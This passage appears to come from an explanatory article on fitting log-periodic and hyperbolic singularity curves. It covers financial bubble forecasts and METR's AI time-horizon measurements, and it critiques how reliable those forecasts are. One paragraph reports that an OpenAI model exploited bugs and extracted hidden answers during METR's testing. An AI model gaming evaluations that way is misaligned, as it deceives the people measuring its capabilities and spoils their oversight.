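The exponent m equals 1 − q, so the example has m = 0.5 (and B = −0.04). If m were above 1, growth would slow down towards t_c, and if it were negative, the price would become infinite. A positive m also keeps the accumulated crash risk finite, which is why some bubbles survive until t_c. (Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, derive m < 1 from the need to limit the total probability of a crash, but the condition that limits it is m > 0.)

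Analysts usually accept a fit only if m is between 0.1 and 0.9 and ω is between 6 and 13. These ranges come from past bubbles. A higher ω would let the curve follow random noise, and a lower one would make the oscillations hard to separate from the trend.

Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999) explain in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that the price is the natural quantity to fit if a crash erases a fixed share of the gains made during the bubble, and the logarithm of the price is right if a crash erases a fixed share of the whole price.

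### Why the oscillations shorten

The cosine completes a cycle each time the time left shrinks by the factor

λ = e^(2π/ω).

If ω is about 9.06, λ is 2, and the oscillation peaks 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before t_c. The cycles between these peaks last 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, shrinking like the doubling times in the first section. The oscillations are called "log-periodic" because they are regular in the logarithm of the time left until t_c. Their amplitude in ln P shrinks with (t_c − t)^m.

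Sornette and Cauwels offer two explanations for the oscillations. The first is that people form groups within groups, of about 3 to 5, then 9 to 15, then 30 to 45 members, so imitation among traders may spread in jumps instead of smoothly. They say only that the pattern in time "somehow" mirrors the social one, so analysts still have to estimate the frequency ω from prices. The second is that two trading styles drive prices up and down. Value investors buy when a price is low, trend followers then push it too high, the value investors sell, and trend followers push it too low.

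Sornette and Johansen checked whether noise alone could produce the pattern. They generated 1,000 artificial price series, each 400 weeks long, from a standard model of market volatility without bubbles, and only two met their criteria. Six of 50 randomly chosen stretches of the Dow Jones index met them, all in the periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. This is reasonable evidence that the standard model leaves something out, although the criteria came from fits to two of those same crashes. Sornette and Johansen point out that the oscillations also occur in systems far from any critical point, so the oscillations do not show that a singularity is coming.

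### Fits that contradict the mechanism

The crash risk h is a probability, so it can't be negative, and the expected price can't fall during a bubble. (The actual price can, because of noise.) The oscillations therefore have to be small enough compared with the overall rise, roughly

m·|B| ≥ ω·|C|.

In an earlier critique, Brée and Joseph observed that many published fits slope downwards at times, and concluded that the mechanism could not have caused those bubbles. Sornette and colleagues call the point "well taken and convincing", but suggest that there are different types of bubbles and only some follow the mechanism.

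The two best fits that Filimonov and colleagues found for the Shanghai index before its peak in June 2015 both violate this limit, with left-hand sides that are only 80% and 83% of the right-hand side. They accept such fits because the limit is derived for a crash that happens in a single jump, while real crashes take weeks or months. This is a reasonable practical choice, but these curves imply a negative crash risk for part of each oscillation, so they only describe the price, and the model's argument that crashes are most likely at t_c doesn't apply to them.

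### How loosely prices determine t_c

Brée and colleagues fitted the formula to the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and kept the best fit from 20,000 starting points. They then calculated how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values. Because some parameters can move together with effects that nearly cancel, the calculation gives one number, an eigenvalue, for each of seven independent directions. A large eigenvalue means that a small move in that direction makes the fit much worse.

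The eigenvalues span at least nine orders of magnitude, so the parameters could move more than 30,000 times as far in the loosest direction as in the tightest while worsening the fit by the same amount. When Brée and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the price, the loosest direction was almost entirely t_c. When they fitted the price itself, t_c was still loose, but A and B were looser. A change in φ can largely offset a change in t_c by keeping the peaks near their observed dates.

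The spread depends partly on units. Measuring t_c in years instead of days would multiply the curvature along t_c by 365², or about 133,000. A simulation measures the accuracy of the dates more directly.

Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series from the formula plus persistent noise like that in the Hang Seng data, and refitted each one as it approached t_c. The average estimate converged on the true date about 60 trading days before it. But an investor has only one price history, and the estimates from single series had a standard deviation of about half the remaining time. With 60 trading days left, that is 30 days, so a 95% interval around the correct date runs from about the next day to 119 trading days ahead. An investor would then learn little more from the forecast than that the bubble should end within the next five or six months.

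Brée and colleagues also give an 80% interval of 40 to 80 days ahead, which extends a third of the remaining time on either side. This does not follow from their standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, as they assume, the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, from 22 to 98 days ahead. Their stated interval would cover only about half the estimates. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the 80% windows in published forecasts are probably too narrow.

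Those windows usually came from refitting the same price history with different start and end dates, much as Johansen and Sornette did to get their 10-year margin around 2052. Brée and colleagues argue that the dates vary between such fits because the fits determine t_c so loosely, and that this variation need not match the real uncertainty.

Their simulation was fairly favourable to the model, because the data followed its formula and the model fits the 1987 crash unusually well. However, they used only one fitting algorithm, which they say handles loose parameters imperfectly, so another might do somewhat better.

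The persistent noise also reveals an inconsistency in the original model. The model includes a random walk, which need never return to the curve, even though fitting a curve treats departures from it as temporary. *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (Lin, Ren and Sornette, 2009) addresses this by assuming that departures tend to shrink.

### Whether the oscillations help to date t_c

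Sornette and Johansen argued in 2001 that oscillations make t_c much easier to estimate because the fit can "lock-in" on them. Suppose the oscillation peaks at months 0, 8 and 12, and the gaps between peaks keep halving. The gaps add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16 months, so t_c is month 16 regardless of the price level.

This method is also sensitive to small errors. Dating the last peak half a month too early or too late moves t_c to month 14.2 or 18.3. With only two peaks, some choice of ω and φ fits any t_c after the second peak. If the peaks are eight months apart, the usual limits on ω narrow t_c to between about 4 and 13 months after the second, but those limits come from other bubbles.

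Brée and colleagues found that leaving out the oscillations made estimates of t_c from real prices only slightly less precise. The oscillations therefore seem to help, but much less than Sornette and Johansen suggest.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum (2001) tested the pattern on American share prices from 1980 to 1987. The oscillations were statistically significant when he used all the data before the October 1987 crash. Without the last year of data they were not, and the best fit put the crash in June 1986, sixteen months early. Sornette and Johansen reply that he discarded the most informative data, and that they would have rejected this fit anyway because one of its parameters had the absurd value of 1,285 years. Both points are fair, but a forecaster a year before the crash would have had only the shortened data, so Sornette and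 Johansen are in effect accepting that the method needs data from close to t_c. They say that their own predictions used data ending within a few months of it.

### A more reliable search

Some published dates differed because analysts could not be sure of finding the best fit. A computer can calculate the best A, B and C directly for given values of t_c, m, ω and φ, but it has to search for those four values. The search can stop at any of many combinations that fit better than similar ones but are not the best overall.

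Filimonov and Sornette removed φ from the search by rewriting the oscillation as

(t_c − t)^m·[C₁·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t)) + C₂·sin(ω·ln(t_c − t))],

where C₁ = C·cos φ and C₂ = −C·sin φ. The computer can calculate C₁ and C₂ directly, together with A and B, which leaves only t_c, m and ω to search for. Filimonov and Sornette tested this on six-month stretches of the Shanghai index between 1999 and 2011, with t_c up to 90 days ahead. They never found more than three competing solutions, and most stretches that qualified as bubbles had only one.

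The new formula is an improvement because two analysts with the same data and settings should now get the same answer, but it does not make t_c more certain. It still has seven parameters and describes the same curves, so a wrong date can still fit almost as well as the right one.

### Intervals instead of single dates

In 2016, Filimonov and colleagues used profile likelihood to express the uncertainty as a range of dates. Their method also gives ranges for m and ω, which matters when analysts use fixed limits to reject fits. One of their two solutions for Shanghai, with t_c on 18 June, had an ω of 5.85. The usual lower limit is 6, so an analyst who applied it strictly would have kept only the July solution. But the range for ω was 5.47 to 6.07, which includes the limit, so there was no good reason to reject the June date.

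The method gave mixed results on past American data. Fits to prices up to 15 April 1987 pointed to October 1987 for stretches of almost every length. For the dot-com bubble, some fits made on 9 February 2000 correctly pointed to about April, but fits made on other dates either failed the usual limits or gave a different t_c. Filimonov and colleagues chose these bubbles because they were well known, so the results cannot show how often the method would give false alarms.

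The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the method assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. Filimonov and colleagues tested it on simulated prices whose errors were independent too. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

The method was better at recognising the end of a bubble after it had happened. Once the simulated price had passed t_c, fits to stretches of data of every length agreed closely on the date. In real markets, the method could identify the turn quite reliably within a few days.

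## What became of the published bubble forecasts

As with eruptions, forecasts dated before the outcome are much better evidence than fits made afterwards. Each LPPLS forecast includes two claims: that a price is in a bubble, and that the bubble will end within a stated period. Since 1995, forecasters have done better at identifying bubbles than at predicting when they would end, though they judged most of the outcomes themselves.

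### A bond crash that did not happen

In May 1995, Sornette privately told the fund manager Jean-Pierre Aguilar to expect a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of the month. Aguilar bought $1 million of put options, which pay off if a price falls, using less than 1% of the money his firm managed. The crash did not come, and he avoided a loss only by trading carefully out of the position. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, by Laloux, Potters, Aguilar and colleagues, disclosed the failure in 1998.

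They did so because other physicists were citing a successful bet on a fall in American share prices in October 1997 but not mentioning the bond forecast. The 1997 bet paid five to one, which suggests option traders had put the chance of such a fall at about 20%. If two bets each have a 20% chance of paying off by luck, at least one will do so 36% of the time.

The October fall also fits the model less well than its date suggests. Earlier lows in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had come 403, 182 and 97 days apart. The gaps roughly halved each time, so the next low was due after about 48 days, and it came after 44. But if the gaps were shrinking towards t_c, another low should have followed at the end of November, and perhaps one more nine days later. Neither came, and the index reached a new high about a month after the October fall, so the forecast had correctly dated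 a dip but not the end of the rise.

Two other physicists, Gluzman and Yukalov, used a related method and also announced the October fall. They then predicted that the S&P 500 would fall by 13% in March 1998, but it rose by 5%. Laloux and colleagues tested this method on monthly prices from 1990 to early 1998. Its average error was between 6% and 12%, depending on how many past months it used. Assuming the price would stay the same gave an average error of 3%.

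### The American decline forecast in 2002

In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that American shares would go on falling along a log-periodic curve, a pattern they called an "antibubble". Its formula reverses the bubble formula in time, so the singularity lies in the past and the analyst extrapolates the decline that follows it. The market recovered from 2003, and the economists Thomas Lux and J. Barkley Rosser cited the failed forecast as evidence against the whole method.

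Zhou and Sornette accept that the forecast failed. In *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market bubbles* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009), they and their co-authors reply that extending a decline and dating the end of a bubble are different tasks that need separate records. This is reasonable, because the 2002 forecast contained no future t_c. They also point out that the forecast was quite accurate for the index priced in euros or pounds, since the dollar had weakened. They don't claim that this makes the forecast a success, and it shouldn't count as one, because they chose the currency after seeing the outcome.

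### China in 2007 and 2009

In September 2007, Zhou and Sornette concluded that Chinese shares were in a bubble that would end in early 2008. Sornette presented this forecast to hedge-fund managers in Stockholm on 18 October. The managers thought it impossible because they expected the Chinese government to prevent any turmoil before the Beijing Olympics in August 2008.

Sornette and Zhou were right about the bubble, but the date they predicted was too late. The main indices in Shanghai and Shenzhen lost more than 70% between October 2007 and October 2008. The Shanghai index had peaked on 16 October 2007, two days before the talk, and the Shenzhen index peaked on 31 October. An index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong peaked on 2 November and fell 25% in less than three weeks. Jiang and colleagues still count the forecast among their successful predictions of a time window.

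The forecast for Shanghai was more exact and was published in advance. On 10 July 2009, Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009) announced in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* that the Shanghai index was in a bubble and would reach its critical point around 17 to 27 July. They had fitted the model ten times to prices up to 9 July, moving the start of the data by 15 days each time. The fits gave critical dates from 10 July to 10 August, and the announced window covered the middle of these dates. They warned that the rise might end in a crash or in a slow decline.

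The index did not turn down during the narrow window. On 29 July it had its steepest drop since November 2008, falling by more than 8% at one point during the day. It recovered to a peak on 4 August, eight days after the narrow window ended but within the full range. It then fell by 22% over the month, the worst result among 89 indices around the world.

This is the strongest of the individual forecasts, because a large fall soon followed a clear public warning. But Jiang and colleagues, who judged it a success, include the original forecasters. They also describe the wider range as 80% likely to include the end of the bubble, whereas in the original document it is only the range of all ten fits. Ten fits to nearly the same prices can't establish such a probability. The forecasters repeated the analysis on 14 July without publishing it and got an 80% range of 19 July to 3 August, which missed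 the peak by one day.

Jiang and colleagues list further successes, including forecasts of the peaks in British house prices in 2004, American house prices in 2006 and oil in July 2008. They don't give the forecast windows, so the list doesn't show how precise the forecasts were. A list that forecasters compile themselves may also leave out failures.

### The 2015 bubble in hindsight

Chinese shares had another bubble in 2015. The Shanghai index rose by 60% in under six months to a peak on 12 June, then lost more than 43% by 26 August. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) reports that the model could have predicted the turn up to two months ahead. This result comes from a test on past data, so it does not count as a forecast.

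Their method also limits how far off a predicted date can be. They accept a fit only if t_c falls after the last price used, and by no more than a third of the period the data cover. With fifteen months of prices ending in mid-April 2015, every accepted date would lie between then and mid-September. Some of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from choosing data that stop shortly before a known crash.

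### Sealed forecasts with digital fingerprints

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, the Financial Crisis Observatory, designed an experiment to answer the charge of reporting only its successes. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) set out to test whether bubbles can be identified before they end, and whether forecasts can bracket the end date better than chance. Each week the group searched thousands of price series for the pattern. When they were confident of a forecast, they wrote it up but published only the document's digital fingerprint, as the team at Axial Seamount later did. They released every document about six months after that, including the failed forecasts. The delay also kept the forecasts from influencing the market.

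For each asset, they fitted the model to many overlapping stretches of prices, then to artificial prices with similar noise. They reported a narrow window containing the middle 60% of the fitted dates and a wide one containing the middle 90%. They sealed the first three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and added cotton on 23 December.

| Asset | Narrow window | Wide window | What happened | Forecasters' verdict |
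|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's stock index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct to 17 Dec 2009 | growth stopped; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wide window | success |
| European corporate bond index | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009 to 9 Feb 2010 | growth had already slowed from 20% to 9% a year in August and September | bubble ended before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009 to 7 Sep 2010 | a 13% fall over 68 days began in the narrow window | success |
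| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009 to 9 Apr 2010 | a 12% fall in the window, then a strong recovery | partial success or failure |

The bond forecast had the weakest support from the start. Only 11 of the 619 stretches of bond prices showed the pattern, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil and 118 of 417 for gold. The largest fall in the bond index after the forecast was 0.7%. By the time they reported the results, Sornette and colleagues had developed a "bubble index" that they said would have stopped them from choosing the bonds. This is a sensible improvement, but a method revised after each round of forecasts needs a new test.

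### No fixed definition of success

Sornette and colleagues acknowledged in the first document that they should ideally have defined success in advance, but left this for later work. When the results came in, they looked at the largest fall in price, the share of days the price rose, and the local growth rate. They had no rule for cases where these measures disagreed.

The verdicts on Brazil and cotton depend on how success is defined. If success requires a fall of at least 10% that begins in the window, gold and cotton succeed and Brazil fails. If it requires growth to stop and not resume, Brazil and gold succeed and cotton fails. Either rule gives two successes out of four, but a forecaster who chooses the rule for each forecast afterwards can claim three.

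One of the measures also used later prices, because Sornette and colleagues estimated the growth rate on a given day from prices up to 60 or 90 days on either side of it. For Brazil, an estimate for the middle of November included prices from the middle of January, when the later fall was probably under way. That fall could have lowered the growth rate they measured inside the window.

They also did not calculate how often windows of this length would succeed by chance. If gold has a fall like this one about once a year, at random, a period as long as its narrow window would include the start of one 26% of the time, and a period as long as its wide window 59% of the time. They themselves noted that cotton's 12% fall was comparable to others in the previous year, so it was hardly a distinctive sign that a bubble had ended.

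A fall in price may also be only a pause. On 3 May 2010 Sornette, Woodard and colleagues reported that the gold bubble had ended within the forecast window. Their paper *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) then listed gold as a bubble again as of 12 May, now priced in Swiss francs. Because the currency differed, the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say what had ended.

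### Seven assets, then twenty-seven

The second round named seven bubbles. Gold, cotton and oil had no predicted end. The other four had these narrow windows in 2010:

- palladium, 5 June to 5 July
- platinum, 2 June to 4 August
- the Nasdaq index of American shares, 5 July to 12 August
- an index of American property companies, 18 May to 16 July

The document that lists these windows leaves their outcomes to a separate analysis, so it adds no successes or failures to the record.

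The third round was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles using prices up to 10 November 2010 and gave end dates for 25 of them. When they revealed the names in May 2011, they scored each forecast 1, 0 or −1, and called the scores "somewhat subjective". They gave 24 of the 27 bubble diagnoses a 1 and the other three a 0. The end dates scored lower, with at least 14 scores of 1, five of 0 and three of −1.

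These scores do not represent 25 independent tests. At least 21 of the 27 assets had a major fall within three days of 10 November, and 23 of the 25 wide windows included 12 November. One fall across world markets could therefore make most of the forecasts look right at once. Some examples show how the scores relate to the windows:

| Asset | Narrow window | Part of the common fall? | Score for end date |
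|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 12 to 13 Nov 2010 | yes | 1 |
| Hang Seng index | 9 Nov to 9 Dec 2010 | yes | 1 |
| FTSE 100 | 27 Nov to 26 Dec 2010 | yes | 1 |
| Taiwan's stock index | 1 Dec 2010 to 3 Jan 2011 | yes | −1 |
| F5 Networks | 27 Dec 2010 to 9 Mar 2011 | no | 1 |
| Jakarta's stock index | 6 Nov to 9 Dec 2010 | no | 0 |
| Starbucks | 8 to 18 Nov 2010 | no | −1 |
| United Rentals | 9 Nov to 13 Dec 2010 | no | −1 |

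Of the 14 clear successes, 13 were assets that took part in the common fall, and the other was one of the four assets in the table that did not. The common fall came before the narrow windows for both the FTSE 100 and Taiwan opened, yet one scored 1 and the other −1. Later price movements may justify the difference, but a scoring rule fixed in advance would have let readers check whether they do.

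Predicting that many markets were about to fall together would still be impressive, but the experiment can't show whether such a prediction was more than luck, because this happened only once and nobody had calculated how often a similar search would precede such a fall. The fingerprints prove that the group did not alter or hide its forecasts, which is an advance on earlier claims, but they don't establish what counts as a correct forecast.

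### Independent tests of the pattern

Researchers outside the group have mostly tested whether the pattern appears before known crashes. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* explains that Feigenbaum's result for the 1987 crash came from daily changes in the S&P 500, which should also oscillate if the price does. That result depended on the last year of data.

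In 2006, Chang and Feigenbaum compared the model with a random walk, in which past prices do not help to predict the next change. The model did no better on the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, find this unsurprising because the comparison ignored how far the price was from the fitted curve each day. If prices tend to return to the curve, that distance should help to predict the next change. The result therefore counts against only one version of the model, and the later version, which allows temporary departures from the curve, might do better.

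Brée and Joseph tested the pattern on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak that was the highest price for about a year. They found 11 crashes. For seven of them, the best fit had an exponent and an oscillation frequency within the published limits.

Seven out of 11 overstates the success, because Johansen and Sornette had set the limits using earlier crashes, including eight of these 11. Of the other three, in 1981, 2000 and 2007, only the 2007 crash had a fit that met the limits. That fit put t_c on the day the crash began, but Brée and Joseph had ended the data at the peak, which an analyst in October 2007 would not have known to do.

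The test also showed how much the results depend on which bubbles are chosen. Johansen and Sornette had left out the 1981 crash, although Brée and Joseph could find no consistent rule that excluded it and kept the others. Johansen and Sornette had also started the data later than the previous low for four of their eight Hang Seng bubbles, by between two months and just over three years. A long flat period justified this for 1978, but the reason was less clear for 1971 and 1994. Different fits to the same data could also give different dates. For the 1980 crash, the published fit put t_c three days ahead, but Brée and Joseph found a better fit that put it 52 days ahead.

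Bolonek-Lason and Kosinski (2010), in *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash*, tried to date crashes from successive lows. For the Hang Seng index, the gaps between four lows were 512, 191 and 102 trading days. The first three lows put the predicted crash date, t_c, about 12 trading days after the fourth low, and the last three put it about 117 days after. They found that the curves described past prices well, but considered the curves' predictive power "doubtful".

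### Missed crashes and false alarms

A useful warning must appear before most crashes and be absent at most other times. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* claims that every major crash after a long bubble in the previous two decades had shown the log-periodic pattern. Even if that is true, it does not show how often the pattern appears without a crash.

Bothmer and Meister tested the warning on the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, using three-year stretches of prices. They applied the theory's condition that the implied crash risk is never negative. According to Brée and Joseph, a crash followed within a year of 229 of the stretches, but the model produced a warning for only 65 of them, or 28%.

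The 28% figure is better than chance only if the model warns less often when no crash follows. Its warnings would be worthless if it also warned in 28% of those cases, but informative if it warned in 5%. Brée and Joseph's test can't measure that rate for the Hang Seng index, because every stretch they fitted ended in a crash. Similarly, the sealed experiment's results include what happened to the assets it selected, but not how many of the thousands it rejected also fell.

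### Bubble scores and AI shares

Some recent work uses the model to measure how overheated a price is, and puts less weight on t_c. In *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), Cao, Shao and colleagues compare each price with its fitted curve and combine the gap with measures of how much news coverage a company gets and how positive it is. A neural network then uses market data to produce a "bubble score". A price well above the curve suggests a bubble, and one below it may be a chance to buy.

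The reported average return of 34% a year from trading American shares between 2018 and 2024 comes from applying the method to past prices, so it isn't a record of forecasts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of whether AI is in a financial bubble, considers the approach relevant because hype itself affects investment and hiring in AI. But it warns that the method may fit the test period too closely, and that the results depend on how the researchers label past bubbles. Even a profitable bubble score would not show that t_c can be predicted, because a trader can make money from temporary mispricing without knowing when a bubble will end.

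*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) tests AI-related shares without using a singularity. It repeatedly checks whether a price has begun to grow explosively, and dates the start of a bubble to when the test statistic passes an upper limit. It finds ongoing bubbles that began in September 2025 for the chipmaker TSMC and in October 2025 for Alphabet and the memory-chip maker Micron, but no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. It gives no date for a crash. The procedure dates the end of a bubble only when the statistic falls below a lower limit, by which time the price has already changed course.

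## Hyperbolas fitted to measures of AI progress

The measure of AI progress that people most often extrapolate is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks to find out how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually finishes much sooner.

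METR assumes that a model's odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply the odds fall as tasks get longer. It then fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. Unlike an exam score, which can't go above 100%, h has no upper limit, so one can ask whether it is heading for infinity.

### One set of readings, five dates

In August 2025, shortly after METR had put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, a user of an online forum fitted the hyperbola K/(t_c − t)^q to METR's readings. The user fixed q at each whole number from 1 to 5 and got five dates. The table also shows the horizon, in hours, that each curve implies on three later days. (These follow from the published fits if a month of work is 167 hours, which makes every curve pass close to GPT-5's reading.)

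| Curve | t_c | 5 Feb 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 1 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 6 November 2025 | – | – | – |
| q = 2 | 6 May 2026 | 21 | – | – |
| q = 3 | 15 November 2026 | 10 | 33 | 83,000 |
| q = 4 | 29 May 2027 | 8 | 19 | 220 |
| q = 5 | 11 December 2027 | 7 | 16 | 95 |
| exponential | never | 6 | 9 | 22 |

The dates are about half a year apart because the 2025 readings give a growth time, (t_c − t)/q, of roughly 200 days whichever curve is fitted. Raising q by 1 therefore moves the predicted date, t_c, roughly 200 days later.

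The fit kept improving until q reached 40, where each doubling is only 1.7% shorter than the one before and the curve is almost exponential. If the spacing in the table continued, t_c for q = 40 would fall around 2046. The user preferred q values up to 3, partly because exponents of this kind are usually close to 1 in physics and partly because the user took a METR researcher's remark to mean that a model able to do month-long tasks could soon do tasks of any length. The researcher replied that the remark did not mean this.

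### Raw values against logarithms

The post's main claim was that a hyperbola fitted the readings much better than an exponential. With q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. Another user read the code and found that the comparison was invalid, because the program had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms.

Fitting raw values gives the long, recent horizons most of the weight. A 10% error in GPT-5's horizon is 14 minutes, which counts for more than a 100% error in a 10-minute horizon. A fit to logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight, so it allows larger errors in minutes for the latest models. The post scored both curves by their errors in raw horizons, although it had fitted only the hyperbola to minimise those errors.

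By that measure, the exponential fitted to logarithms had a total error of 1.29, against 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When the second user fitted the exponential to raw horizons, like the hyperbola, its error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. An earlier comment by the same user gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which is still higher than the exponential's. Fitting the hyperbola to logarithms raised its error to about 6.9. The original poster accepted the correction and put it at the top of the post.

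METR had already compared such fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the user who found the error also tried a double exponential, which looked almost the same as the exponential, and an S-curve, which fitted more closely but had more parameters. The correction removed the evidence for a singularity but did not show which of the remaining curves would continue to fit.

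### The first three dates

The horizon did not become infinite on the date predicted by the hyperbola with q = 1. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure is twice what the exponential from August 2025 predicted and close to the 10 hours predicted by the hyperbola with q = 3. The curve that fitted best in August did not give the best prediction for February, though the comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, which changed its estimates for older models too.

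On 8 May 2026, two days after the date for q = 2, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At that point the hyperbola with q = 3 implied a horizon of 33 hours, and the exponential implied 9 hours. The measurement shows that progress was faster than that exponential implied, but not by how much.

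The curve with q = 3 predicted a horizon of 83,000 hours, or more than forty years of work, by the start of November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published five days after the curve's t_c. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with the curve's prediction of an infinite horizon at t_c.

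The update also found that models failed to design any new AI evaluations that METR staff judged useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are weaker evidence against the hyperbola, because the original horizon covers only tasks whose success a computer can check.

The two dates in 2027 have not yet passed, but the curves that predict them already look too steep. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The curves with q = 4 and q = 5 predicted 220 and 95 hours, respectively, by the start of November. The estimate is extrapolated from another index, so it makes the 2027 dates unlikely but does not rule them out.

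### A test with a ceiling

METR has trouble measuring horizons above 16 hours because of how it calculates them. If a model completes 75% of 16-hour tasks (odds of 3 to 1), its horizon is 48 hours with β = 1 and 144 hours with β = 0.5. Only longer tasks could show which value is right. The version of the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them.

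Suppose that all 31 tasks took 16 hours and β were 1. A model with a horizon of 160 hours would fail about three of them, one with a horizon of 480 hours would fail about one, and one with an infinite horizon would fail none. One faulty task that nobody could solve would make the model with an infinite horizon look like the 480-hour one. A model with a finite horizon could also complete all 31, and its best-fitting horizon would then be infinite.

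A ceiling on scores can hide a singularity or create one. Once models complete nearly every task, their scores barely change whether their abilities are levelling off, growing steadily or heading for infinity. Repeating the tasks gives limited help because a model often gets the same result every time. METR runs each task six times, but GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

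Cheating makes some measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

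The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis, accounting for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, K in the hyperbola is too large by that factor and t_c does not change. An error that grows with task length would change t_c. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

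The time horizon could also grow at a different rate on a different set of tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of real work inside Google and OpenAI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks). Extrapolating METR's 80% horizon gives values 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so a curve fitted to OpenAI's records would rise more slowly than METR's.

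### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The forum post judged its curves on the data used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compares how well different curves predict later models. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used four series:

- its own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
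- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

It fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The first was a straight line. The second was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which AI companies have trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The third could bend once, wherever the data best supported a bend. The other five were a line with a slowly rising slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

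For the METR series, Epoch fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, predicted the values for models released in the following months, and recorded the errors. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. The main score was the average error over a six-month forecast. Epoch also left out single observations or blocks of them to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

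The pair of straight lines fit best on three of the four series. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, perhaps because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

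A straight line through the logarithms of time horizons is an exponential. Epoch's result for METR therefore describes a switch from one exponential to a faster one, much like Hanson's phases of economic growth, and exponentials have no singularity. But the evidence against the hyperbola is not decisive. Epoch says that several accelerating curves predicted well on each of the three series, so it can't determine the growth rate.

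Epoch fitted the hyperbola a + b/(t_c − t) to the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the horizon itself grow like the exponential of 1/(t_c − t). Epoch's eight curves did not include the hyperbola from the forum post, so the comparison does not test it directly.

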